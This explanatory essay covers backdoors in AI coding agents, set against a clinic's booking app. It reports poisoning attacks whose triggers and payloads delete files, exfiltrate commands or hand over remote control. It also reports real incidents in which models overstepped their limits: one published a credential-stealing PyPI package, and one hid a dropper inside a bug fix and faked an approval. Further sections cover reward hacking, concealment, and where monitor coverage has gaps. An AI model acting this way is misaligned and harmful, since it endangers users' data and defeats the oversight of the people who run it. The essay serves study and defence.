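The usual way to create a model backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the payload. Some earlier work concerned models that suggest the next lines while a programmer types. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) cites several such attacks, including *TrojanPuzzle* (2024). A poisoned model of this kind can suggest an unsafe line, but the line enters the code only if the programmer accepts it.

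In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, in which a model wrote vulnerable code instead of secure code when the prompt stated a certain year. According to Syros and colleagues, this behaviour persisted through later alignment training, so a company that received such a model could not assume that ordinary safety training had removed the backdoor.

Poisoning may also require less access than it first appears to. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, even though larger models train on more text. The same batch of planted documents can therefore still work when it makes up a much smaller share of the data. This means the culprit could be anyone who can get enough documents into the training data, not just the model's own developers, though the documents would still have to get past any filtering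 the developers do.

Later work used different payloads and trigger locations. *BadAgent* (2024) trained agents to misuse their tools, for example to steal secrets or corrupt files. The trigger could be in the user's request or in a tool's output, and the behaviour could persist after further training on clean examples. However, the tasks in these studies were fairly short. Today's coding agents reason at length, take many steps and send tool calls to their harness in a fixed format. It wasn't obvious that a backdoor would survive in such a model without making it worse at its tasks.

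### Kerkoporta's attack on the developer's computer

Syros and colleagues tested this in *Kerkoporta* by altering two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which anyone can download and modify. In their scenario, a stranger publishes an "improved" version of such a model and developers install it. After that, the stranger can't control the model or choose who uses it.

The researchers inserted the trigger, a meaningless string of characters, into five public software projects, either as a file name or as text inside a file. They then gave the agent a harmless job, such as summarising the project. The trigger reached the model when the agent listed or read the files. It would be hard to detect with a filter that looks for prompt injection, because it contains no instruction.

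The first of the three payloads deleted the agent's working files, the second made the computer send the attacker every command that ran on it, and the third let the attacker connect to the computer and control it. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the payload ran and had its intended effect.

All three payloads act on the computer where the agent works, and none puts code in a website. The highest success rate in the paper's abstract, 96.2%, therefore doesn't measure the chance that an altered model would slip hidden access into the clinic's app. An attacker could presumably choose a payload that edits the app, since a tool call can write a file as easily as it can run a command. That might be harder to do well, because a secret login has to fit the code around it, while a command to delete files is the same in every project.

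On a hosted app builder, the payloads would run on the platform company's computer. The third would still be serious for the clinic, because someone who controls that computer could change the project's code directly or copy its keys.

The two models learned the backdoor from recordings of work in Claude Code, but it also worked in two harnesses they had not seen during poisoning:

| Harness | Success with the 4B model | Success with the 9B model |
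|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi, an open-source harness | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Codex takes shell commands in a different form, which probably explains the lower rates. The attack also worked much more often with more poison. In Claude Code, on the five unfamiliar projects, it worked in 33% to 63% of runs with the smaller of two doses, depending on the model and payload, and in 84% to 95% with twice as much. On tasks similar to the training data, even the smaller dose worked in at least 86% of runs, so testing only on such tasks would have overestimated the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects.

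False triggers were rare. One of the main tests had a false trigger rate of 5%, and the others had none. Each test had about 100 runs without the trigger, so a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The results don't show that the backdoor would stay inactive across thousands of projects.

Poisoning made both models worse at ordinary programming, which might have put users off. A short round of reinforcement learning, in which a program scored the models' attempts at practice tasks, repaired some of the damage without weakening the backdoor. The smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of command-line work, fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning, then rose to 35.6% after the extra training. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems from GitHub, the same model's score recovered to 40.9%, slightly below its original 42.9%.

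The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 54.3% to 47.3%, mostly because it ran out of time on some tasks. The paper's warning that an altered model can outperform the original therefore applies mainly to the smaller model on one benchmark. Still, the scores would not have alarmed someone choosing which model to download.

### Agents that learned unsafe habits from practice tasks

In experiments from September 2026, Roesner and Kohno studied self-modifying agents, which try practice tasks, review what went wrong, and rewrite their own tools or instructions before trying again. An attacker supplies practice tasks that the agent can pass only by writing unsafe code, and hopes that the agent will keep writing it afterwards. The experiments did not change the model's weights. The attack updates one on compilers that Ken Thompson described in 1984.

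They tried this on three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. The flaw that carried over best was skipping certificate checks. A certificate lets an app confirm that it has reached, for instance, the real email service. If the clinic's server function skipped this check, anyone able to intercept the connection could pose as the email service and read each patient's name and appointment time.

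After the poisoned practice, the researchers gave each agent neutral tasks that never called for the flaw. They used Qwen3.5-397B as the underlying model in the first two systems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the third:

| Unsafe code on neutral tasks | DGM, with a changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips certificate checks | 30 of 30 in both runs | 30 of 30 in both runs | 30 of 30 in both runs |
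| Accepts sign-in tokens without checking their signature | 43 of 48 | 15 of 48 | 35 of 48 |
| Loads configuration files unsafely | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30, in a milder form | 23 of 30, in a milder form |
| Returns every record when a request contains a keyword | 12 of 30 in one run, none in the other | The agent never adopted it | The agent never adopted it |

Agents that practised on a clean version of the certificate tasks wrote safe code every time. Those that practised on the contaminated version often skipped the certificate check even in larger tasks where contacting a website was incidental, such as fetching a user's profile picture. One Hyperagents agent skipped it in a function that the researchers had named `secure_fetch`.

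The second flaw in the table would be the most dangerous for the clinic. When a patient signs in, her browser receives a token that identifies her, with a digital signature that shows nobody has altered it. A server that doesn't check the signature will accept a token written by a stranger, including one that identifies the stranger as the receptionist.

The last row is the closest to a deliberate software backdoor. In the clinic's app, such a backdoor would be a function that normally returns one patient's record but returns the whole patients table when the request includes the word "export". In the first version of this test, the practice tasks contained the backdoor, but agents could pass without reproducing it, and it did not carry over to neutral tasks. The second version required agents to reproduce it. Qwen3.5-397B in the DGM then wrote the backdoor into 12 of 30 answers on neutral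 tasks in one run. Those functions returned a record marked "SECRET" when the request was for something else. Most of the other 18 answers were too broken to run. A second run produced no backdoors on neutral tasks.

Roesner and Kohno think the models treated the backdoor as specific to the practice projects and so had no reason to repeat it elsewhere. Skipping certificate checks, however, is a familiar shortcut that programmers sometimes use legitimately, for example with an internal test server. SICA and Hyperagents both identified the missing "export" feature as the cause of their failures. In the four rounds of changes the researchers observed, both responded by writing themselves general advice about handling hidden tests.

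Missing access checks, the flaw most similar to an absent row-level rule, did not advance beyond the preliminary tests. Neither of the two models tested proposed a tool with this flaw in any of 40 attempts. Even without an attacker, however, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, left out the check in six of ten answers to the clean tasks.

This pattern suggests that poisoned training is better at spreading flaws that look like careless mistakes than at creating backdoors that only the attacker can use. An attacker can deny having planted the careless-looking flaws, but anyone can exploit them.

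These results may not generalise far. The DGM's standard prompt includes an instruction to avoid improvements that suit only particular tasks, and the attack worked there only after the researchers changed that prompt, which a real attacker couldn't do. Even with the changed prompt, Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack. Every task in the poisoned practice sets encouraged the flaw, and Roesner and Kohno don't know whether a few bad tasks among many good ones would have the same effect. As far as they know, nobody uses these three systems to write production code.

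### Further practice on clean tasks

The contamination usually survived when the agents moved on to clean practice tasks. The agents kept modifying themselves during these tasks, but the model's weights never changed. After several more rounds, the DGM agent still skipped certificate checks in 28 of 30 answers, and the SICA and Hyperagents agents skipped them in all 30. The clean tasks didn't penalize skipping the check, because code without it also passes when the certificate is valid.

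The researchers then tried CWEval, a general benchmark for secure code, with a certificate task added. This left 27 unsafe answers from the DGM and 30 from each of the other two agents. Only tasks designed to penalise this exact flaw substantially reduced those numbers, to eight for the DGM and zero for the other two. Only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely, while SICA kept a conditional version. A defender would therefore have needed to know about the specific flaw in advance to remove the harmful instruction.

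SICA's committee of three AI reviewers, which examines each proposed change, approved the harmful instructions. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a narrower rule, but the unconditional rule stayed because it passed the practice tests. When the researchers added a fourth reviewer for security, it approved the first unsafe change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and then rejected the next one. All the answers after that rejection were safe.

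### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The most discussed evidence about a widely used model is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions. Most versions included an irrelevant mention of a kind of organisation, a political topic or both. The company ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 runs, or 250 per version. Another AI model graded the security of the code. In a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

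R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred, which CrowdStrike calls an increase of almost 50%.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web app, using a longer prompt about Uyghurs that combined several sensitive topics. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form, a database of usernames and passwords, and an administration panel, but no real login check. Anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. CrowdStrike says it found severe flaws every time it repeated the test, and 35% of the versions stored passwords with weak protection or none. A site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

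This example is most like the clinic's booking site, and an owner who tried the sign-up form would have thought it worked. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it built either site, so the comparison is hard to judge.

Uren, who writes a security newsletter, suspected that CrowdStrike was "cherry-picking". In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), published by Lawfare, he pointed out that the company gave an exact figure for one very specific scenario but none for prompts that mentioned Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the control system. He assumed the results for those prompts were less bad.

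The number of versions makes this a serious objection. A rough calculation, assuming that the runs were independent and that the baseline also had 250 runs, suggests that about two of the other 120 versions would look at least as bad as the Tibet one by chance. CrowdStrike's claim that several related topics (Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet) led to significantly less secure code is better evidence than any single percentage, because such results would be unlikely to cluster by chance on topics that the Chinese government objects to. But outsiders can't check that claim without the figures for each topic.

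*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes a failed replication by the forum user gersonkroiz. It compared two of the sensitive topics with a neutral control in four ways and found no noticeable difference in any of them. One comparison copied CrowdStrike's approach, with 20 tasks run five times each. Another used 282 samples from an existing security test, with automatic code analysis instead of an AI judge.

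These tests may have been too small to detect a difference. Reliably distinguishing a 19% rate from a 27.2% rate takes roughly 400 runs of each version, and the first test had 100. Its judge also rated about 85% of the neutral answers as vulnerable, so the sensitive ones had little room to score worse. The replicators say their lack of security experience, or details missing from CrowdStrike's account, could explain the result.

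Even if the effect is real, it would be a poor backdoor, because its success rate would be 27.2% and its false-trigger rate 19%, and an attacker wants the two as far apart as possible. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have unintentionally given words like "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected the code it wrote.

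Ordinary sensitivity to wording may also explain part of the effect, since any extra phrase changes the prompt. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) studies how typos, paraphrases and other small changes to a prompt affect the security of generated code. General sensitivity to wording wouldn't explain why politically sensitive phrases should have the strongest effect, if they do.

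Training almost certainly made R1 refuse some requests on a political topic. It refused 45% of programming requests for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the work. CrowdStrike ran the bare model, with no outside filter that could have blocked the answers, so the refusals must come from the weights. However, users can see a refusal, and it doesn't harm anyone's data.

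### Tests on newer models

In a similar test in May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). The tasks included building a complete web app with user accounts and an administration console, and some prompts described the user as working for the US government.

Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the government user. The largest increase was 130%, for Qwen3-Coder. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, showed no change, and Claude's code became more secure. Kimi refused politically sensitive requests as the other Chinese models did, so its result counts against a simple explanation based on country of origin.

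According to the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?*, none of the models generated backdoors. Booz Allen says in the main report that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it recommends banning Chinese models from US government work and critical infrastructure. The company has its own platform for testing AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

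Booz Allen made 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, largely because the models refused so many requests. With five models, eight tasks and 27 descriptions of the user, there were 1,080 possible combinations, so each had less than one scored run on average. Refusals can also distort the comparison, since the remaining code may come from different tasks for different users. These results make it more plausible that the user's identity affects the security of code written by some newer models, but they don't confirm CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek-R1 or show that anyone trained a backdoor into a model.

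### Looking for a model backdoor before use

Contamination like that in Roesner and Kohno's agents is comparatively easy to find because it sits in tools and written instructions. A person can read an instruction to disable certificate checks for every web request and see what is wrong with it, but can't read a change in a model's weights that way. Syros and colleagues say that no established procedure can certify a downloaded model as free of backdoors, though a tester may still find a particular one.

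The simplest approach is to run the model and compare its code in different situations, as CrowdStrike did. This could work well on a strong backdoor with a broad trigger. If a model left the row-level rule out of 96% of clinic projects and 20% of others, ten requests of each kind would usually reveal the difference. The comparison would not find a trigger like Kerkoporta's, because nobody would guess the string. Another attack that Syros and colleagues describe, *MetaBackdoor* (2026), uses the length of the input as its trigger, so a tester who tried only suspicious words would miss it.

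Testing also has to take place in the harness where the model will work. In one Kerkoporta experiment, the backdoor depended on a particular Claude Code tool. With that tool available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of runs on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. The attack never succeeded without the tool or in Pi, even though the trigger string was still present. A company could therefore test the model with the exact trigger in a simplified environment and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

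Signs of an attack can also appear in the model's written reasoning. The trigger came up in the reasoning of Kerkoporta's models before they acted on it, and when the researchers trained the models without this step, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Someone reading the reasoning could have caught the attack in progress, but the agent's final reply to the user covered only the finished job. Severi and colleagues (2026) have since trained a model whose reasoning looks harmless while it produces the attacker's chosen output. Reading the reasoning also helps only after the trigger has appeared.

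The model's internal state may give an earlier warning. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* describes a probe, a small program that reads this state at the end of the prompt and predicts whether the code will be insecure. The probe was designed for weaknesses caused by accidental changes in wording, so it might not detect a planted backdoor. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a platform company has if it runs an open-weight model itself, but not if it rents a closed model from another company.

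Syros and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from, isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and giving it only the tools it needs. Isolation would limit all three of their payloads, but it wouldn't stop the agent from leaving a row-level rule out of the clinic's database, because writing those rules is part of its job.

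## Whether a model would plant a backdoor of its own accord

If the clinic's app builder is honest, nobody has tampered with its model, and the agent reads no planted text, a backdoor could come only from the model itself. The model would need the ability to write one, an opportunity, and some inclination. Current models have the ability, and an app builder gives them the opportunity, but the evidence of inclination is much weaker. In 2026 several models attacked real systems during security tests, and one agent hid malicious code in a bug fix. None of them was building a website, and they appear to have been trying to complete tasks that people had set them.

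### Ability and opportunity

Writing a backdoor is easy. The secret code in the clinic's login check takes one line, and a model can expose data just by leaving out a row-level rule. Planting a backdoor undetected while somebody is watching is harder, and researchers measure that skill by telling a model to try. One such test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary job and a suspicious side task to complete unnoticed. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model in February 2026, was significantly better at this than its earlier models.

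METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined that result in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. METR expected that extra training could raise the score. But Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and the model's true performance was probably lower. METR's own preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade a monitor competently even without writing out their reasoning first.

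The clinic's agent would need less skill than these tests require, because the manager can't read the code and may have no one else to read it for her.

The agent's permissions give it the opportunity to plant a backdoor. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that the model has the opportunity, inside the company, to take most of the harmful actions the report considers, so Anthropic doesn't count limited access as sufficient protection. The clinic's agent has access to far less, but it controls the database rules that protect patients' records.

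### What a model could want with the clinic's data

A model has no obvious use for patients' records, which a criminal can sell. A secret login would benefit the model only if a later session had a reason to use it.

A model might plant a backdoor to help future models. An AI company might worry that today's model will leave weaknesses in the company's own systems so that a later model can escape monitoring or tamper with safety research. A later model could benefit from this because the company's computers train and run it. It would gain nothing comparable from breaking into the clinic's site, where it would find only appointment times and phone numbers.

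A model might also need resources for a job it is already doing. During one of the 2026 incidents, a model searched for payment credentials and cryptocurrency because it needed a phone number to open an email account. The clinic's email-service key might be more useful to such an agent than the patients' records. But the agent would probably use the key right away, so it wouldn't need a backdoor that lasts for months.

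A model would most plausibly create a backdoor as a shortcut, such as by opening a database table to everyone because a row-level access rule was blocking a page. Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview did put a vulnerability in code, it would most likely be a side effect of getting around a technical obstacle.

An open table like this falls between a flaw and a backdoor. The agent changed the rule deliberately, and the change is undisclosed if the agent's summary to the manager omits it. But the open table gives the model no advantage over anyone else, so it fails the usefulness test.

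### The package that Mythos 5 published

The best-documented real incident involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only by invitation. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, it ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models.

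Anthropic reconstructed what happened over the model's 1,881 actions:

1. By about the thirtieth action, the model had found credentials that gave it access to the real internet.
2. It read a document saying that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI, the public registry.
3. It decided to register the name itself, publish code that steals credentials, and wait for the user to install it.
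4. Registering an account took most of the session. The model tried many email providers and looked for a phone number before a disposable email address finally worked.
5. It published three versions of the package, and 15 real computers installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them.
6. One of those computers leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real company's live database.

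PyPI removed the package within an hour. If an ordinary developer had installed it before then, the code would have run on that developer's computer. An app's build process could also have installed it.

The model appeared to be trying to solve the exercise. Anthropic found no other goal and no attempt to hide what the model had done. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this more or less at face value. On July 30 the company called this incident and two others closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

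The follow-up experiments explain the change of view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the session on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the systems as real for about 1% of its actions. When the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but behaved much the same. It reliably abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a line of text said explicitly that the target was a live computer on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the reruns.

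In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped its attack 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The clinic's manager might state her access rules once, at the start of a session that lasts for hours. The experiment concerned an attack already under way, so it doesn't show that a rule about patients' records would lose its effect in the same way, but it is a reason to repeat such rules.

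Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

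Three other Claude models also broke into real systems during exercises from the same outside partner. One of them, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and related work, and found no other incidents as severe as these four.

### Malicious code inside a bug fix

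Of these events, the one that came closest to planting a backdoor in somebody else's software happened in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of that report, AISI ran one challenge 122 times between July 25 and 28, using several models. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and removed its normal safeguards. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the cyberattack filters switched off.

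In ten of the runs, or about 8%, a model acted against real targets on the internet without anyone directing it to. Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent searched for an open-source project by keyword and chose the wrong one. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get past the sign-up checks. It then offered the project a real bug fix that hid a dropper, a small program that installs other malicious code, and used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

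This case passes the concealment test more clearly than the PyPI incident does. The useful fix gave the project a reason to accept the code, and the false approval made the code look safe. The agent evidently had the skills to plant hidden access in a program that other people use. An agent that builds the clinic's site wouldn't need most of those skills, because it already has permission to write the code and often to publish it.

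The motive is less certain here than for Mythos 5's package. The agent picked the wrong project, which suggests it was still pursuing the target in its exercise rather than collecting access for its own purposes. But Anthropic hadn't reviewed the transcripts when it published its August report, and its later study of the PyPI incident left those transcripts for separate analysis.

### Bad habits that spread beyond their training

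A model that has no use for patients' records might still acquire harmful tendencies by accident. A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people who made it or use it. The misalignment is *emergent* when training rewards one narrow kind of bad behaviour and the model then behaves badly in other ways too.

In the February 2025 experiment that gave the effect its name, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The code was insecure in both cases, so the effect seems to have come from the deception implied by the original examples.

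Reward hacking might have a similar effect in ordinary training. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing it properly, for instance by writing a program that only produces the answers the tests expect. In February 2026 Anthropic said that reward hacking that spreads into other behaviour was the main way it could foresee models developing dangerous, consistent goals in the near future. METR thought this focus was too narrow, because misalignment could plausibly also come from earlier stages of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text or from example answers.

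It's unclear how far these findings apply to the models people use. Anthropic says it has trained misaligned models on purpose, but that small changes to its normal training don't readily produce consistently or subtly misaligned models. That work used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and the company says this significantly limits its confidence. Anthropic has also argued that subtly bad training data would be unlikely to outweigh a large amount of ordinary data. METR replied that the company hadn't explained its reasoning and that the claim wasn't obviously true.

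For the clinic, a model's general tendency to write bad code is probably a bigger risk than a plan to plant a backdoor. A plan to keep a secret login working for years would require the model to hide it, leave it alone in later sessions, and eventually use it. A model that has only picked up careless or hostile habits is more likely to leave the patients table unprotected and do nothing further.

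### Anthropic's ratings from February to August 2026

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. These reports have included code backdoors as a possible route since a trial version in October 2025, which listed them as "Code Backdoors to Help Future Misaligned Models" (Anthropic, 2025). That trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the overall risk at very low but not fully negligible.

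Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, sets out the reasoning on backdoors in more detail. Opus 4.6 could leave weaknesses in the company's code that later models would find easily and staff would not. It could also give engineers innocent explanations for any suspicious code they noticed. Anthropic rates this route as needing few harmful actions but complex ones, because a useful backdoor has to meet two conditions that pull against each other:

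- It must make break-ins much easier than the weaknesses already in the code do.
- Later models must be able to find it more easily than staff can. If they can do so only because they are far more capable than the staff, they would probably gain little from having a backdoor.

Satisfying both would take careful strategy or many attempts, and the model would have to avoid raising alarms throughout. The report then lists three protections and rates each of them moderate:

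- Opus 4.6 probably lacks the inclination. It didn't plant backdoors in honeypot tests, which offer a model a staged opportunity to misbehave, even when the scenario involved important internal code.
- Staff and automatic monitors watch the model's work and its proposed code changes. Catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, since the company would then look for the rest.
- Ordinary security measures, such as limits on traffic to the internet, would make a backdoor harder to use.

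The protections for this route were the same in April, when Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, but the company was less sure of them. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far but judged it riskier than its predecessors because it was more capable and worked with less supervision. The model sometimes ignored instructions in order to get past an obstacle. In fewer than 0.0002% of its responses, it was also dishonest about this or made it harder to notice. Anthropic thought it possible but unlikely that the model would work around a security restriction and leave a permanent vulnerability.

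| Report | Main models | Overall risk from misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

These ratings cover every route to a catastrophe, so the increase in August doesn't mean Anthropic thought backdoors in particular had become more likely. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in its description of Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". The August 14 report raised it back to "low". According to ai.rud.is, the main reason was AISI's tests. Anthropic said its own arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating as a precaution.

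The central claim in August was that current models are unlikely to be good at hiding their behaviour from the company's oversight. Finding no misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it if models can't hide it well, but much weaker evidence if they can.

### Objections from reviewers

METR agreed with the February report's overall rating and its conclusion on backdoors. It found no significant problems in the reasoning or evidence for the backdoor conclusion, but was uncertain about one of the underlying claims, that Opus 4.6 could not hide harmful goals during testing. Models may behave well in a honeypot because they recognise that it is artificial. METR also said it would have been less confident in the overall rating if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

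METR saw an unredacted version of the report and asked more than two dozen follow-up questions, so this was a serious check. But it was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication, an arrangement METR says it wants to move away from. Anthropic's review led to only one change, a rewording of a minor point.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with the August report's "low" rating but doubted that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. The company had run 141,006 evaluations with unintended internet access, and it found the three break-ins among them only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. The objection is strong because it rests on incidents that the company's monitoring missed.

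The monitoring figures that ai.rud.is took from the report support it. One of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. The incidents behind the higher rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. In a separate case, an agent that no automatic monitor covered deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, but a backdoor there would not have removed anything for them to notice.

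### Which arguments hold for a booking site

Anthropic's reports mostly concern its own systems. The February report also covers other AI companies and major governments, while the April report leaves out external use because few customers had access to Mythos Preview. A backdoor in a clinic's website would not count as a catastrophe in these reports, so a rating of "low" or "very low" doesn't directly measure the risk to the clinic's patients, though some of the reports' arguments still apply to them.

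| Argument for low risk | At Anthropic | In the clinic's app |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no lasting harmful goal | Tests and internal use have found none | Applies if the builder uses the same model in a similar way |
| A useful backdoor is hard to design | It has to get past experts and add to existing weaknesses | Fails, because leaving out one database rule is enough |
| Monitors would catch some attempts | Staff and other models check part of the work | Mostly fails, unless the platform company or the model's developer looks |
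| Someone reviews the code | People and a Claude model review important changes | Often nobody does |
| Network limits make a backdoor hard to use | The company restricts traffic to the internet | Mostly fails, because the site has to accept requests from the public |

The argument about inclination applies best to app builders, because building an app for a clinic doesn't make a model inclined to seek out phone numbers. But the honeypot tests that Anthropic cites on this point involved high-stakes code inside the company, and an app builder adds its own standing instructions and tools, which can change how a model behaves. Evidence from Anthropic's internal setting is therefore only moderately good evidence about app builders.

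Of Anthropic's safeguards, monitoring carries over least well to the clinic. Anthropic can miss most attempts and still uncover the problem, because finding one would lead it to search for the others. If the clinic's manager misses the only attempt in her app, nothing else will alert her to it. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, said that without monitoring, models could already "do a lot of quite scary things", and he was referring to Claude Opus 4, a much older model. The August report argues that customers' use is less risky than Anthropic's own, partly because customers give models less freedom. That may be true of large companies with engineers, but it is probably not true of an owner who accepts every change without reading it.

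The model's supplier could fill part of this gap. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It has already found cases where someone used a compromised account against the customer's own systems. The same records could help detect a model that repeatedly weakened its customers' access rules, but only if someone designed a monitor for that.

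Very rare behaviour also adds up on a large platform, so an owner can't assume that a low rate means it never happens. Suppose, using an invented figure, that an average project takes 50 responses from the model. A platform with a million new projects a week would then produce 50 million responses. Anthropic's upper limit for dishonesty or concealment by Mythos Preview was 0.0002%, and at that rate up to 100 of those responses a week would involve a model hiding a shortcut. However, the rate comes from one model doing a different mix of work, and few of the shortcuts would concern anyone's personal data.

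METR's point that weeks of public use have passed without a major incident is also weaker here. It works for conspicuous events, such as an agent attacking a company, because the victims notice. A secret login harms no one while it is unused, so it can go unnoticed, and a database table left open would look like a careless mistake. A lack of reported cases would therefore be good evidence that models aren't openly sabotaging the apps they build, but poor evidence that they never leave themselves a way in.

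A later session would also have to find the opening. If the model had marked it with a recognisable sign, the same sign would tend to appear in many unrelated apps, and a platform company that stores the source code of millions of projects could search for it. That search would miss an opening left by a missing database rule. Such an opening needs no sign, because any later session could discover it by requesting the patients table.

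## Security scanning of the code and the running app

A platform company searching its customers' apps for backdoors would start with ordinary security tools. Static analysis examines code without running it, while dynamic testing runs the app, sends it requests and records what happens. On the clinic's booking site, a free database check would flag the permissive rule within seconds, but most scanners would miss the login check that accepts a fixed code. The alerts also need careful review, because scanners raise many false alarms and deliberate backdoors are presumably rare.

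### Pattern rules and data-flow tracking

The simplest scanners compare source code with a list of patterns. React Doctor's *Supabase table created without Row Level Security* documents one such rule. The rule would not match the clinic's appointments table, which has row-level security on but also has an extra policy that lets everyone read it. According to React Doctor, a match proves only that the code fits the pattern, so a person still has to check whether the code is harmful.

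Semgrep, a widely used scanner, lets people write their own rules. A rule for the clinic's login check could match any function that compares its input with a fixed word and then returns `true`. This would catch `clinic-7788`, but also a lot of harmless code, such as a function that returns `true` when a slot's status is "free". A programmer who got dozens of those alerts would soon turn the rule off.

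Data-flow tracking follows information through the program instead. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, explain it in terms of sources, sinks and sanitizers. A source is a place where untrusted data enters, such as a field in a web request. A sink is an operation that can do damage with the data, such as a command to the operating system. A sanitizer is a step in between that makes the data safe. Suppose patients can look up a booking by its reference number:

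1. The scanner marks the number as untrusted, since a visitor can type anything into the box.
2. It follows the number from variable to variable, and into any longer text that the code builds from it.
3. If that text ends up inside a database command without passing a sanitizer, the scanner reports the whole path. A visitor could type a piece of SQL into the box, and the database would run it.

Data-flow tracking finds nothing to report in the clinic's login check, because the function only compares the stranger's code with a fixed word and never passes it to a dangerous operation. The method is better suited to a function that copies form data to an outside address, provided the scanner treats the form as a source and outgoing requests as a sink. Replit's *Agent security scans* describes a scan that can report sensitive data flowing to outside services.

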